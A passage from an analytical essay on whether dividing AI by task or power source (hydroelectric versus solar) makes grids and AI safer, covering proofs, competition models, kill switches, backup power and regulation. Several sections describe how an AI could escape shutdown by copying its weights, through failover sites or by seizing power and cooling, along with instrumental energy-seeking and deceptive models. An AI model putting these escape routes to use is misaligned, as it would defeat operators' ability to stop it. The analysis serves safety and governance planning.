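1. Engineers, with help from AI, write the safety requirements and the physics of the grid as mathematics.
2. A powerful general AI produces a narrow controller, together with a proof that the controller will stay within the requirements.
3. A separate program checks the proof, and the utility uses the controller only if the proof is valid.
4. While the controller runs, other software monitors whether the real grid still matches the mathematical description.

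The general AI never has to operate the grid, and nobody has to trust it, because a proof is much easier to check than to find. The method would also address the difficulty of proving that systems that learn from data are correct, by requiring the AI to supply the proof. When Dalrymple wrote, his teams were still developing the mathematical languages for the method, and he said it needed significant work before anyone could use it in critical infrastructure.

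A proof protects the grid only against dangers that the requirements and the description include. One of Dalrymple's sample requirements is never to let the voltage fall below a set level. The Iberian collapse came from voltage that was too high, so a controller that met only this requirement could still have contributed to it. A description of the Spanish grid might also have omitted the behaviour of small rooftop solar systems, which disconnected as the voltage rose and which operators could neither observe nor control. Monitoring might have revealed that the grid did not match its description, but there would have been very little time to act.

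Dalrymple wrote before investigators had established the causes. Many of the investigators' remedies need no advanced AI, such as connecting voltage-control devices automatically, correcting protective settings and requiring solar plants to respond to voltage. These changes are easier to understand and test than advanced AI, so a grid operator would have good reason to make them first.

Proving that each controller works on its own may not prove that the whole grid works. In the two-controller example, an engineer could correctly prove that each controller settles any imbalance when nothing else is correcting it, yet the two would still fail together. A useful proof has to account for the other controllers. For instance, the grid operator could set a maximum share of the imbalance that each plant may correct, with all the shares adding up to less than 2. Each owner would then only have to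 prove that its own controller always makes some correction and never exceeds its share. In the simple example, this would guarantee that the imbalance shrinks, and no owner would have to reveal how its controller works. Narrow controllers suit this approach because the condition each one has to meet is short and exact.

### What separate controllers would contain

Separate controllers would limit harm that depends on access to a particular plant, which is the purpose of least privilege. As long as the solar AI had no connection to the dam, an intruder who took over the solar AI could not use it to open the dam's gates, and a faulty update to it would leave the dam's software unchanged. This separation is especially valuable for a dam above a town.

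Separate controllers would contain a loss of electricity only if the rest of the grid could replace it. Grid operators generally plan for the sudden loss of any one major component, a rule that engineers call *N−1*. That planning usually covers the loss of one solar farm, but it may not cover the loss of a whole energy source. If a single AI had controlled every solar panel in Spain and Portugal on the day of the blackout, one fault could have affected 20.1 GW, equal to about two-thirds of demand. Giving each energy source its own AI would therefore create a few very large points of failure. It would be safer to limit how much generation any one AI controls, whatever the energy source, and to avoid installing the same update everywhere at once.

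Many small controllers can still act together if they respond to the same signal. REE notes that solar plants can change their output within seconds when electricity prices move. If a hundred independent solar AIs each stopped selling when the price fell below zero, they would all cut output at the same moment, even if they shared no software and did not collude. Limiting how fast each plant may change its output would help, and the expert panel recommended smoothing such changes.

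Separating the controllers would help least with disturbances that spread through power lines, such as excess voltage, falling frequency or two controllers correcting the same error. Preventing these requires common rules for how plants respond, enough reserves and testing the controllers together. A utility could keep its hydroelectric and solar AIs separate and still run both in one simulation of the grid before connecting either to real equipment.

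## Giving AI systems separate power supplies

In the second reading of the energy proposal, a dam powers one AI's computers and a solar farm powers another's, whatever work the two AIs do. This division could be meant to stop the AIs competing with each other, to stop them competing with people, or to let people switch off one AI without stopping the rest. Separate supplies can help with the first aim but do little for the second. The third depends more on switches and copies of the software than on where the electricity comes from.

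### Competition between AI systems

Ecologists have long studied how species that need similar things can live side by side. One answer is *niche partitioning*, in which the species divide the available resources between them, as when one bird eats seeds from the ground and another eats insects from bark. Badali and Zilman (2020), in *Effects of niche overlap on coexistence, fixation and invasion*, use the standard Lotka–Volterra equations for two competing species:

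d*x*₁/d*t* = *r*₁*x*₁(1 − (*x*₁ + *a*₁₂*x*₂)/*K*₁)

d*x*₂/d*t* = *r*₂*x*₂(1 − (*x*₂ + *a*₂₁*x*₁)/*K*₂)

Here *x* is the size of each population and *r* is how fast it grows when it is small. The *carrying capacity*, *K*, is the population the species could sustain if it lived alone. The overlap, *a*₁₂, is how much one member of species 2 slows the growth of species 1, relative to one more member of species 1. It is 0 if the species occupy separate niches and 1 if they occupy the same one.

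The two species coexist stably if each can recover after becoming very rare. When species 1 is rare, species 2 has a population of about *K*₂, so species 1 grows at a rate of *r*₁(1 − *a*₁₂*K*₂/*K*₁) per member. This is positive if *a*₁₂*K*₂ is less than *K*₁. The same reasoning applies to species 2, so the condition is

*a*₁₂ < *K*₁/*K*₂ and *a*₂₁ < *K*₂/*K*₁

If the carrying capacities are equal, both overlaps must be below 1, which means each species limits its own growth more than the other's.

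For two AIs, *x* could stand for the number of computers each one runs on, and *K* for the number that its electricity could support. Suppose that one AI has power for 100 computers and the other has power for 60, and that the overlap is the same in both directions:

| Overlap | Computers running the larger AI | Computers running the smaller AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 93 | 13 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 0 |

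Once the overlap between the two AIs' power supplies reaches 0.6, the smaller AI disappears. With no overlap, neither AI affects the other, so completely separate supplies end their competition for electricity.

People are a third consumer, and separating the AIs does nothing for them. Cui, Marsland and Mehta (2024), in *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology*, show how competition arises from the resources that consumers share. For resources that arrive from outside, such as sunlight or river water, the strength of competition between consumers *i* and *j* has the form

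α*ᵢⱼ* = Σ *s* *cᵢ* *cⱼ*

The sum runs over all the resources. For each one, *cᵢ* and *cⱼ* measure how readily the two consumers take it up, and *s* is a weight that depends on its value and abundance. Dividing α₁₂ by α₁₁ gives the overlap *a*₁₂.

If one AI uses only hydroelectric power and the other uses only solar power, their sum is zero because every term contains a zero. But people use both sources, so their sum with each AI is positive. Suppose a region has 100 megawatts (MW) of hydroelectric power and 100 MW of solar power, and people need 60 MW of each. If one AI takes 60 MW from the dam and the other takes 60 MW from the solar farm, people are left with 80 MW instead of the 120 MW they need. They would have the same 80 MW if each AI split its 60 MW between the two sources.

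Cui and colleagues also give a general form of the competitive exclusion rule, which is that no more consumers can stably coexist than there are resources. Two AIs and the human population would be three consumers on two sources, so this model predicts that at least one of them will disappear. This prediction shouldn't be taken literally, since people have other sources of energy and can make laws about who receives energy. But the model does not support the idea that separating AIs from each other protects people.

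The comparison with species is weak in other ways. An animal's body limits what it can eat, whereas a computer runs equally well on electricity from a dam or a solar farm, so one new cable could end the separation. AIs also need chips, data and customers, and may compete for these even if their power supplies are separate. And an AI's owner can copy it onto a thousand machines in an afternoon, if the machines are available, whereas an animal population grows gradually from what it eats.

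Competition between AIs may even help prevent collusion. Drexler's conditions for preventing it include opposed goals, and two AIs that compete for the same electricity have a reason to report each other's misconduct. Separate supplies would remove that reason.

### Competition with people

An AI might leave human energy supplies alone if it preferred something else. *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer mkualquiera, predicts that a superintelligence would come to want things that people have no use for, and would move to places better suited to computing, such as orbit, the deep ocean or asteroids. People would go on exchanging food, care and crafts with one another, and eventually it might seem to them that superintelligence had never happened.

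Mkualquiera calls this outcome a *separation equilibrium* and thinks trying to prevent it is the greatest danger. If people forced a superintelligence to remain part of their economy, it would have to compete for the resources they need.

One reader asked why people should expect to survive until the separation, since a superintelligence might block out the sun for ten years to gain computing power and only afterwards learn how to do without Earth's resources. Mkualquiera conceded that the transition would be extremely dangerous and that the best policy would be not to build a superintelligence at all, but expected someone to create one by accident eventually.

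Another objection was that an AI starting on Earth can reach Earth's resources more easily than distant ones. Mkualquiera replied that the difference is not so great, and that Earth contains only 0.0003% of the solar system's mass and energy. People would therefore only have to make Earth slightly harder to take apart than everything else.

The objection is stronger than the reply, because the AI's choice of source depends on the cost of its next unit of energy, not on the total supply. Suppose its first gigawatt (GW) on the ground costs $40 per megawatt-hour, each further gigawatt costs $2 more because the AI has to outbid more people, and power in orbit costs $100. The AI would take about 30 GW on the ground before orbit became cheaper. If it needed 1,000 GW, it would get 97% of its energy from orbit and still take 30 GW from people. Energy in space would limit the amount the AI took from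 people, but not to zero.

People could make an AI take less energy on the ground by making that energy more expensive, for example with taxes, or harder to take, for example by guarding power lines. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) treats the danger from a misaligned superintelligence as a new case of the old problem of constraining a powerful agent, and disputes the view that such an AI must destroy humanity.

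An AI with its own solar farm would still have reason to want power from other sources. Energy is useful for almost any ambitious goal because computation uses energy, and more computation lets an AI try more plans and check them better. If each attempt to design a better turbine has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, 200 have an 87% chance and 300 have a 95% chance. Even though the goal doesn't include acquiring energy, an AI that understood its situation could work out that electricity from a nearby dam would help.

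Developers could train the AI to prefer its own supply, but they would be relying on that training to hold in untested situations. A physical limit is more dependable. Operators could install equipment that cannot carry more than the agreed power, and give the AI no control over that equipment, no money to buy electricity and no authority to order a new connection. A capable agent with an open-ended goal needs such a limit, but an AI that only forecasts river levels does not.

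People's demand for AI, rather than any AI's own plans, is already driving competition for electricity. According to the International Energy Agency's latest outlook, as summarised in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than the year before. The agency expects their consumption to double to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with centres designed for AI responsible for about three-quarters of the increase. That total would be an average of about 114 GW.

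The agency also tracked 93 large AI sites. Their combined capacity grew from less than 2 GW to about 17 GW in two years, according to TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*. When complete, the sites could need about 50 GW, comparable to Great Britain's demand. All the world's data centres, including those that do no AI work, have a capacity of about 120 GW.

Pressure on electricity grids is greatest where data centres cluster. Developers have proposed far more capacity in Denmark, Finland, Texas and Northern Virginia than the grids there can support, though they will not build all of it. The World Economic Forum (2026) reports that Ireland's grid operator has restricted new connections around Dublin. The International Energy Agency found no consistent link between data centres and higher electricity prices, but households could pay more if grid companies spread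 the cost of new lines and power stations across everyone's bills.

Assigning each AI an existing power station would not relieve this pressure, because the station's previous customers would need electricity from elsewhere. Building a new station for the AI would help if it did not take land, water or equipment that other customers needed. Ireland has moved in this direction by requiring new data centres to provide new generating capacity.

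### Cutting off one system

A data centre can buy solar power without depending on the solar farm to keep running. Under a typical contract, its owner pays the farm to put a certain amount of electricity into the grid, often counted over a whole year. The grid mixes this with electricity from other plants, and the data centre draws on whatever is running at the time, which at midnight might be gas and nuclear power. If the solar farm broke down, the AI would keep working. In a blackout like the one in Spain and Portugal, an AI with a solar contract and an AI with a hydroelectric contract would both lose their grid power at once.

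The energy companies buy can differ greatly from the energy that runs their computers. Data-centre developers are the world's biggest corporate buyers of renewable energy, but the International Energy Agency expects gas to provide about 60% of the electricity for American data centres by 2030, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. It expects coal to provide about half in China. The match should be closer in Europe, where it expects renewables to provide about 70%.

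A physically separate solar supply has to keep the AI running at night. Suppose a data centre needs a constant 100 MW, and its solar panels average a quarter of their maximum output. It would need 400 MW of panels, plus a battery that could deliver 1,400 megawatt-hours through 14 hours without useful sunlight. Five dull days with a fifth of the usual output would leave it short by 9,600 megawatt-hours, almost seven times what that battery could deliver. These figures ignore energy lost in the battery and the shorter days of winter, so a real system would need more.

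A dam can generate at night but may run short of water in a drought. At the dam in the earlier flood example, supplying 50 MW takes about 94 cubic metres of water a second. If the river fell to 40, the reservoir would have to provide the other 54, which would lower the water by about a metre a day. Each cubic metre would produce less power as the level fell, so the operators would have to release more. Even if all 60 metres of water were usable, the reservoir would be empty in less than two months. The farms and towns downstream would probably also need the stored water, so an AI with its own dam could compete with people more directly than one on the grid.

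The owner could avoid these shutdowns by connecting a gas generator or the public grid, but the AI would then no longer depend on one source. If two AIs on different sources relied on the same gas pipeline for backup, a pipeline failure could disrupt both when their main sources fell short.

If an AI controlled a dam and ran only on electricity from that dam, a fault that stopped the turbines would also switch off the AI, just when the operators needed it to restart the turbines. The AI would therefore need a battery or another power supply.

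Operators can switch off an AI without giving it a separate power station, by disconnecting its data centre from the grid at the site's own circuit breaker. If two AIs ran at different sites, each with its own breaker, operators could cut off either one even if both sites used the same mix of hydroelectric and solar electricity. If both AIs ran in the same building, it might be impossible to cut off only one this way, even if their owners had bought power from different sources.

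Cutting the power to a data centre stops the machines there but does not delete the software or stop copies elsewhere. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which someone could copy in about 13 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits a second. The copy would need suitable chips at its destination, but it would run on any electricity.

People who control a power station control the AI it supplies only if they also control where the AI's parameters can go. The developer could keep the parameters on machines with very slow outside connections and require two people to approve any transfer. Control of the power supply matters more when training a large new model, which may need a great many chips in one place for months. Cutting the power could delay training considerably, since the developer could not easily move it to a few rented machines.

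### Safety measures through the energy sector

The 2026 forum post that treats energy infrastructure as an extra layer of control over AI accepts many of these limits. Its proposals go well beyond an emergency switch and begin before a data centre opens:

- **Before connection**, the owner would disclose who will use the site, whether it will train or run the most advanced models, and how someone could shut it down. Independent auditors would check these claims, and the answers could affect how much power the site received and how soon.
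- **During operation**, the owner would report large increases in computing or backup power and important changes in what the AI does or who its customers are.
- **In an emergency**, the authorities could order a site to reduce its power or shut down, under rules agreed in advance.

A separate authority with the right expertise would judge whether an AI model was dangerous, so grid operators would not have to. The electricity system would supply information and a means of enforcement.

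Some of what this would require already exists for other purposes. The Canadian utility Hydro-Québec has a separate category for customers who use at least 50 kilowatts for cryptocurrency computing. On two hours' notice, it can make them reduce their demand to 5% of its recent peak, for up to 300 hours a year. During the Texas winter emergency of February 2021, the grid operator cut off about 10,500 megawatts of demand to protect the rest of the system. These cases show that a utility can treat one kind of computing differently and cut demand quickly, though the customers were not trying to prevent the cuts.

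The post's most interesting argument is that an AI that depends on a large site cannot escape human control through software alone. It also has to secure electricity, cooling, fuel and the cooperation of staff, or find another site. Preparing for this might take longer and give people more chances to notice. The argument is plausible for an AI that needs thousands of specialised chips, but much weaker for one that can run on a few machines. It also relies on the AI not already managing the power and cooling, a job a company might well give it to save money.

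In a short forum post, Horn, a specialist in electric grids, argues that governments could require a "kill switch" at data centres on the grounds of protecting the grid, without mentioning AI safety. Horn estimates that electricity makes up about a quarter of a data centre's cost, and considers it an advantage that grid rules attract little public attention. Such rules may pass faster, but whoever can switch off a data centre could also use that power to silence a company's critics or favour its competitors. The longer forum post acknowledges the danger of abuse and calls for clear triggers, time limits and later review.

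Cutting power to a dangerous AI can harm people who have nothing to do with it, because the same building may host a hospital's records or a telephone network. Owners could reduce this risk by putting such services on separate circuits and listing in advance what can be shut down. They may learn how from trials of flexible electricity demand. The World Economic Forum describes one called DCFlex, an EPRI programme begun in 2024, in which more than 20 utilities and large technology companies are testing on real grids how data centres can adjust their electricity use. Owners cooperate in such trials, so the results provide little evidence about stopping an AI when its owner or the AI itself resists.

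### Backup power and shutdown

Data centres commonly have batteries that take over when the grid fails, and generators that start soon afterwards. This equipment responds the same way to an accidental outage and a deliberate shutdown, so cutting the grid connection would start the backup supply.

Suppose that the grid is unavailable 0.1% of the time, that each backup fails on 5% of the occasions when the data centre needs it, and that an attempt to cut off any one supply works 95% of the time. If all these failures are independent, adding supplies has the following effect:

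| Supplies | Time without power | Chance that a shutdown works |
|---|---|---|
| Grid only | 0.1% | 95% |
| Grid and one backup | 0.005% | 90% |
| Grid and two backups | 0.00025% | 86% |

Each backup makes an unwanted outage 20 times rarer, but it also gives the people shutting down the AI one more supply to cut.

Engineers can avoid much of this conflict by placing the shutdown switch after the point where all the supplies join, just before the AI's computers. One switch would then cut off every source, and the backups would still protect against ordinary power failures. Cooling, lighting and the equipment that records what happened could stay on. But a false alarm would stop the AI however many backups it had, and an intruder would have a strong reason to attack the switch. Attackers have built malicious software, TRITON, to interfere with the systems that safely shut down industrial plants.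 A switch that people can only operate by hand on site would be harder to disable over a network.

Switching off the power at one site would not control backups at other sites. Companies often set up a second data centre to take over automatically when the first one fails, to avoid interrupting service. If a dangerous AI lost power, this arrangement could restart it within minutes in another city, on another source of electricity. Anyone planning a shutdown would have to disable the automatic transfer first and rehearse the procedure at every site that held a copy.

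## Whether specialisation can be kept up by markets or law

An AI system stays narrow only if the people who could broaden it decide not to at every update. Separate power supplies and switches do nothing to keep it narrow. Companies will keep systems narrow on their own where that earns or saves them more money. Otherwise, a law would have to require it.

### The commercial pull towards one system

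A developer pays once to train a general model and can then sell it for thousands of jobs. If training cost $1 billion and 10,000 customers split that equally, each would pay $100,000. A specialised model that cost one customer $300,000 to build would have to be noticeably better to compete. Skills also carry over between jobs. A model that can read a turbine contract can already read most of a maintenance report, so the second job costs much less to add than the first.

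Buying separate systems means writing separate contracts. If a utility gets its river forecaster from one company and its battery scheduler from another, the contracts have to specify what data each company will supply and who pays when the combined schedule fails. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite economic research on why companies take over several stages of production. They often do so because such contracts are hard to write or because the two sides have different information. One study they cite found that Swiss electricity companies that did this coordinated their investments better and carried less financial risk. A utility with one AI supplier would save on contracts for the same reason.

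Economics also has arguments for specialists. Adam Smith observed that dividing work raises output, but only as far as the market can absorb it. A forecaster for one unusual type of dam may have a dozen possible buyers in the world, too few to pay for its development. Under David Ricardo's theory of *comparative advantage*, a weaker producer can still find work because the stronger one gains most by concentrating on its most valuable task. A general model might beat a small forecaster at everything and still earn its owner more by drafting contracts. But this holds only while the general model's time is scarce. If chips are cheap, its owner can run a second copy to do the forecasts.

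### What Stein's paradox implies

The statistician Charles Stein discovered Stein's paradox in 1955. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest that it may partly explain why models improve when they learn from all kinds of data, though the paradox is easy to overstate.

Suppose a company wants to know how far the average output of each of *p* power stations differs from a standard forecast. It has one measurement for each station, *x*₁ to *x*ₚ, with independent, normally distributed errors of variance 1. The obvious method accepts every measurement as it stands, and its total expected squared error is *p*. The best-known alternative, the James–Stein estimator, multiplies every measurement by the same number:

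estimateᵢ = (1 − (*p* − 2)/*S*) *x*ᵢ

where *S* is the sum of the squares of all the measurements. This usually pulls each estimate towards zero, and a surprising reading at a solar farm changes the estimate for a dam hundreds of kilometres away. The total expected squared error becomes

*p* − (*p* − 2)² × (mean of 1/*S*)

With three or more stations, this is less than *p* for any true values. With two, the correction is zero, so the methods are identical.

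Only the total is sure to improve. In the following example, nine of ten stations match the standard forecast exactly and the tenth, perhaps the only dam in the group, is five units above it:

| Expected squared error | Separate estimates | Pooled estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine ordinary stations | 1 | 0.59 |
| The unusual station | 1 | 2.7 |
| All ten together | 10 | 8.0 |

Pooling helps the company that owns all ten stations but harms anyone who depends on the dam. El-Mhamdi and colleagues word the theorem so loosely that a reader could expect pooling to improve every estimate, which it doesn't. A utility estimating only two numbers, one for its dam and one for its solar farm, would gain nothing from the classic result.

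Stein's paradox holds even when the quantities are unrelated. When they are related, pooling can improve the estimate of each one, and this is probably the larger reason general models succeed. Rain and cloud come from the same weather, so a model that learned about both might forecast both better. A utility could get much of this benefit by giving its two AIs the same weather forecast and keeping everything else separate, though an error in that forecast would then affect both.

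### When a specialist is cheaper

Large models are expensive to run, which gives specialists a market. Let *B* be the cost of building a specialist, *s* the cost of running it once and *g* the price of asking a general model to do the same job. The specialist is cheaper after *n* uses if

*n* > *B* / (*g* − *s*)

Suppose a specialised forecaster costs $200,000 to build and almost nothing to run, and a general model charges five cents a forecast. The specialist pays for itself after four million forecasts. A company that forecasts every five minutes for 500 plants would reach that number in four weeks. A utility with one dam and an hourly forecast would need more than 450 years. So companies with large fleets have a financial reason to use specialists, and small utilities have a reason to rent a general model, unless they can buy a specialist that someone else has already built.

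Published comparisons of language models also favour small ones for repetitive work. Belcak and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia argue in *Small Language Models Are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that a model with seven billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. The software company Predibase reported in *LoRA Land* (2024) that small models fine-tuned for single tasks beat GPT-4 on accuracy by an average of ten points across 31 tasks. Predibase sells fine-tuning, and GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the size of that lead is weak evidence about current models.

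These comparisons support dividing AI less than they appear to. The "specialists" in them are general language models with extra training, so they keep most of their other abilities. A market that rewards such models saves electricity and money, but it doesn't produce systems that lack dangerous abilities.

### Why tools become agents

A narrow system can also gain the power to act. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that AI that only advises will lose to AI agents that act, because agents are faster and can direct their own learning. A person who needs five minutes to check each recommendation can approve 12 an hour, while a competitor who removes that person can act on thousands. An agent can also choose which data to examine, which experiments to try and which calculations to run, so it may become more intelligent than a passive system that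 takes whatever its makers supply.

The argument about learning is the deeper of the two, but it does not require an AI to have power over anything outside its computer. An AI river forecaster that decides which old floods to study again is choosing its actions, even though it cannot open a floodgate. Designers could allow this kind of agency without letting the AI act on the outside world.

The strength of the argument about speed depends on the job. A dam's operators plan most releases hours ahead, so waiting five minutes for an engineer makes almost no difference. An owner who would have to pay for a flood also has a reason to keep the engineer. That incentive is much weaker when the owner keeps the savings and other people bear the damage. Companies' enthusiasm for agents since 2025 suggests that Gwern was broadly right about what buyers want, at least where mistakes do little harm.

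Aguirre acknowledges that much of this pressure exists and would resist it by law. *Keep The Future Human* proposes allowing powerful "Tool AI" only if people stay closely involved in what it does and make the important decisions themselves. To the extent that a system acts on its own, its makers would also have to guarantee limits on what it will do, by giving a probability of failure and justifying that figure. Aguirre expects that limits on computation would push companies to make smaller systems "better, more diverse, and more specialized", so the law would create the market that specialised systems lack. He concedes that this would delay cures for diseases, but argues that people can wait for them until someone can build stronger AI safely.

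Aguirre would also let people combine tools into a system that is general and highly capable, as long as no component comes close to AGI and people can monitor and control the whole. The proposal relies on knowing how the parts will behave together, which is hard even for two controllers on one grid.

### Five kinds of rule

A law that preserves specialisation has to define which systems it covers. It could define them by their use, their capabilities, the amount of computation used to train them, their developer, or whether they combine autonomy, generality and intelligence.

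Legislators designed most of their existing tools for narrow AI. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain why these tools fit general models badly. A model that scores loan applications has a stated task, a limited range of inputs and known right answers, so two auditors with the same data should get the same result. A general model has no stated task to test. They cite a New Mexico bill that would require companies to disclose who owns their datasets and which factors in the data produced an output. A bank could do this for a loan model, but hardly for a model trained on much of the internet.

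Responsibility for harm is also harder to assign with a general model. The maker of a loan model usually works with the bank and can foresee how the model might cause harm. The developer of a general model cannot foresee most of its uses, and other companies may retrain it and build it into their products. A court would then struggle to separate one company's contribution from another's in the way it might separate a faulty brake from the rest of a car.

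Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regulating uses and their consequences. At a dam, the rules would apply to any system that opens the gates, whatever kind of AI it uses. Of the five approaches, only this one directly follows the division between hydroelectric and solar power, because a regulator could license one system for each.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) objects that rules on how AI is used can cover far too much. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have covered any AI decision with a material effect on a person's access to jobs, banking or other services. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed a written risk assessment, because the site's software decides who sees the advertisement. The paper also points out that some dangers arise in training. If a model has learned to deceive people, the utility that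 uses it is poorly placed to find out.

Rules on capability would address such dangers most directly, but a regulator can apply them only to abilities that somebody has measured. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under stricter law, the company has a reason not to look for it. Abilities are also hardest to judge during training, when knowing about them would be most useful.

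**Training compute** is easier to measure. The most ambitious proposal based on it is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and required approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The treaty would explicitly exempt safe AI with a specific application, such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will to sign it.

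The amount of computation is only a rough guide to danger. A climate model may need a great deal of it and pose no threat. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics because it spent more time working on each question. Developers also keep finding more efficient methods, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in just over four years and would escape the treaty's monitoring. They would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, a step they call controversial and normally a bad idea.

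Companies may also change their methods to escape a technical definition. Wang and colleagues give the example of European rules on genetically modified crops, which covered one laboratory technique. Some seed producers switched to causing random mutations with radiation and chemicals, and the resulting crops may be no safer. Wang and colleagues would use technical limits only if rules on use are impractical, the risk is severe and comes from the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harm. A dam controller does not meet the first condition, because a regulator can inspect the dam. Superintelligence might meet all three, since a rule on its use could come too late.

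Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer. Their sample law covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI. The company would have to manage the risks of everything it does, including how it guards its secrets and combines its models. They describe a developer with a skilled agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. Each might pass a test alone, but together they could be a serious threat. A rule for the whole company could cover that combination, but it wouldn't keep any system narrow. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave narrow AI out of their proposal.

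Aguirre's proposed limit on combining autonomy, generality and intelligence comes closest to requiring specialisation. Developers could still build systems that are strong in one of these properties or, with great care, two. But the limit requires measuring all three properties, while the capability rule requires only one measurement. Two of the properties can also change after the sale, when a customer adds tools or connects several systems.

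| What the rule depends on | When it would cover a hydroelectric AI | An easy way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | It does a listed job | Describe the job differently |
| Capability | It has a listed dangerous ability | Avoid testing for the ability |
| Training compute | It contains a large model | Train more efficiently, or combine small models |
| Developer | A very large AI company made it | Spread the work among smaller companies |
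| Combination of properties | It is an agent built on a strong general model | Sell the parts and let customers connect them |

### Electricity under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act combines several of these approaches. It regulates *high-risk* systems mainly by use, and general-purpose models by their breadth and training compute.

A system can be high-risk in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), which are not binding. It may be a safety component of a regulated product, or itself such a product, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. Or its purpose may be on the list in the Act's Annex III, which includes the supply of electricity. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) summarises the draft's three conditions for this second route:

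1. The maker intends the system as a *safety component*, meaning that it directly protects the physical infrastructure.
2. The system helps to manage or operate the infrastructure that supplies electricity.
3. The organisation using it is a "critical entity", one that a government has officially designated as essential.

An AI that watches a grid's data for anomalies in load, stability or shutdown procedures is high-risk under these conditions, but one that forecasts demand to make the grid more efficient is not, as long as other equipment handles safety. Most AIs that forecast river flow or solar output would therefore fall outside the category. An AI that looks for cracks in a dam would probably fall inside it if the dam's owner was a critical entity. Keeping an engineer in charge would not change the classification, which, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains, depends on the system's intended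 purpose.

This test does not fit the reservoir controller in the earlier flood example well. Its makers built it to maximise energy sales, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, excludes systems that only perform functions such as performance optimisation and automation. The makers could argue that the controller has no safety function, although it can flood a town. A regulator might answer that any system that operates a spillway controls a physical danger, but the makers' stated purpose would count against that argument.

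The third condition leaves another gap, because a hundred small solar farms may each be too minor for any government to designate, yet their AIs could all cut output at once when the price of electricity falls.

Suppose a company uses a general-purpose model for the same job as a specialised anomaly detector. Whatever the job, the Act requires the model's developer to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses *systemic risk*, and the developer must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

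A company that turns a general model into an anomaly detector has the same duties as the maker of a specialised one. These duties cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. A utility that repurposes a general system for this job itself can also take on these duties, because it can count in law as the provider of a high-risk system.

The dates differ for the two kinds of duty:

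| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of developers of new general-purpose models |
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation enters into force |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the uses in Annex III, including electricity supply |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for Annex III systems that public authorities were already using |

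The duties for electricity supply were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to December 2027, partly because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late. A private utility that starts using an anomaly detector before then may never have to comply, because the duties apply to a system already in use only if its design changes significantly. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* reports that some new provisions narrowing the term "safety component" apply only from 2 August 2028, so the category may change eight months after the duties begin.

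### Whether specialists face stricter rules

El-Mhamdi and colleagues complain that intensive lobbying left the Act stricter on some specialised models than on those that claim general abilities. They are right about one comparison, between a specialised anomaly detector and a general chatbot. The detector's maker will have to meet all the high-risk duties, but the chatbot's developer won't as long as it doesn't offer the chatbot for anomaly detection, even if the chatbot could do the job. If an engineer pasted grid data into the chatbot and acted on the answer, the utility might take on a provider's duties, but regulators could enforce them only if they learned of the use.

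The complaint fails when both systems officially do the same job, because the high-risk duties are then the same and the general model's developer has further duties. The high-risk duties may even be harder to meet with the general model, because a company can examine 20 years of its own grid records for errors but can't do this for training data that another company collected from the internet and has only summarised. The Act places very few duties on a river-forecasting system outside the high-risk category, fewer than on the developer of any general-purpose model. It sets strict rules for certain jobs but gives companies little reason to choose a narrow system for them.

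Supervision does differ between AI systems. The EU's AI Office oversees systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group made both the model and the system. National authorities supervise most other systems, and they keep responsibility in some areas that already have their own regulator. Different authorities could therefore supervise the AIs at two neighbouring plants, and someone would have to make sure that one of those authorities examined the connection between the plants.

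### What an inspector would have to check

Inspectors can check limits on computation by counting chips. Under the draft treaty, governments would locate AI chips, track new ones from the factory and ban any group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, outside monitored sites. Inspectors would initially have continuous access to the monitored chips to determine whether they were training a new model or running an existing one. For medium-sized training runs, they would also check that developers used only approved methods.

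The chip limit supports the limit on training because someone who hid a group of 16 chips could not quickly train a model above the ban. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them need about two weeks for 10²² FLOP and four years for 10²⁴. But if training became three times as efficient each year, after three years the same chips could train an equally capable model in less than two months instead of four years.

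An inspector cannot tell whether a model is narrow from the chips or the number of operations used to train it, since both could be the same for a model of clouds and a model of human conversation. To grant an exception for a specific application, the inspector would have to examine the training data, the form of the inputs and outputs, and any general model the developer started from. This is manageable for a solar forecasting model trained on temperatures and satellite images. It is much harder for an assistant trained on billions of pages, because no list of test questions can prove that an ability is absent.

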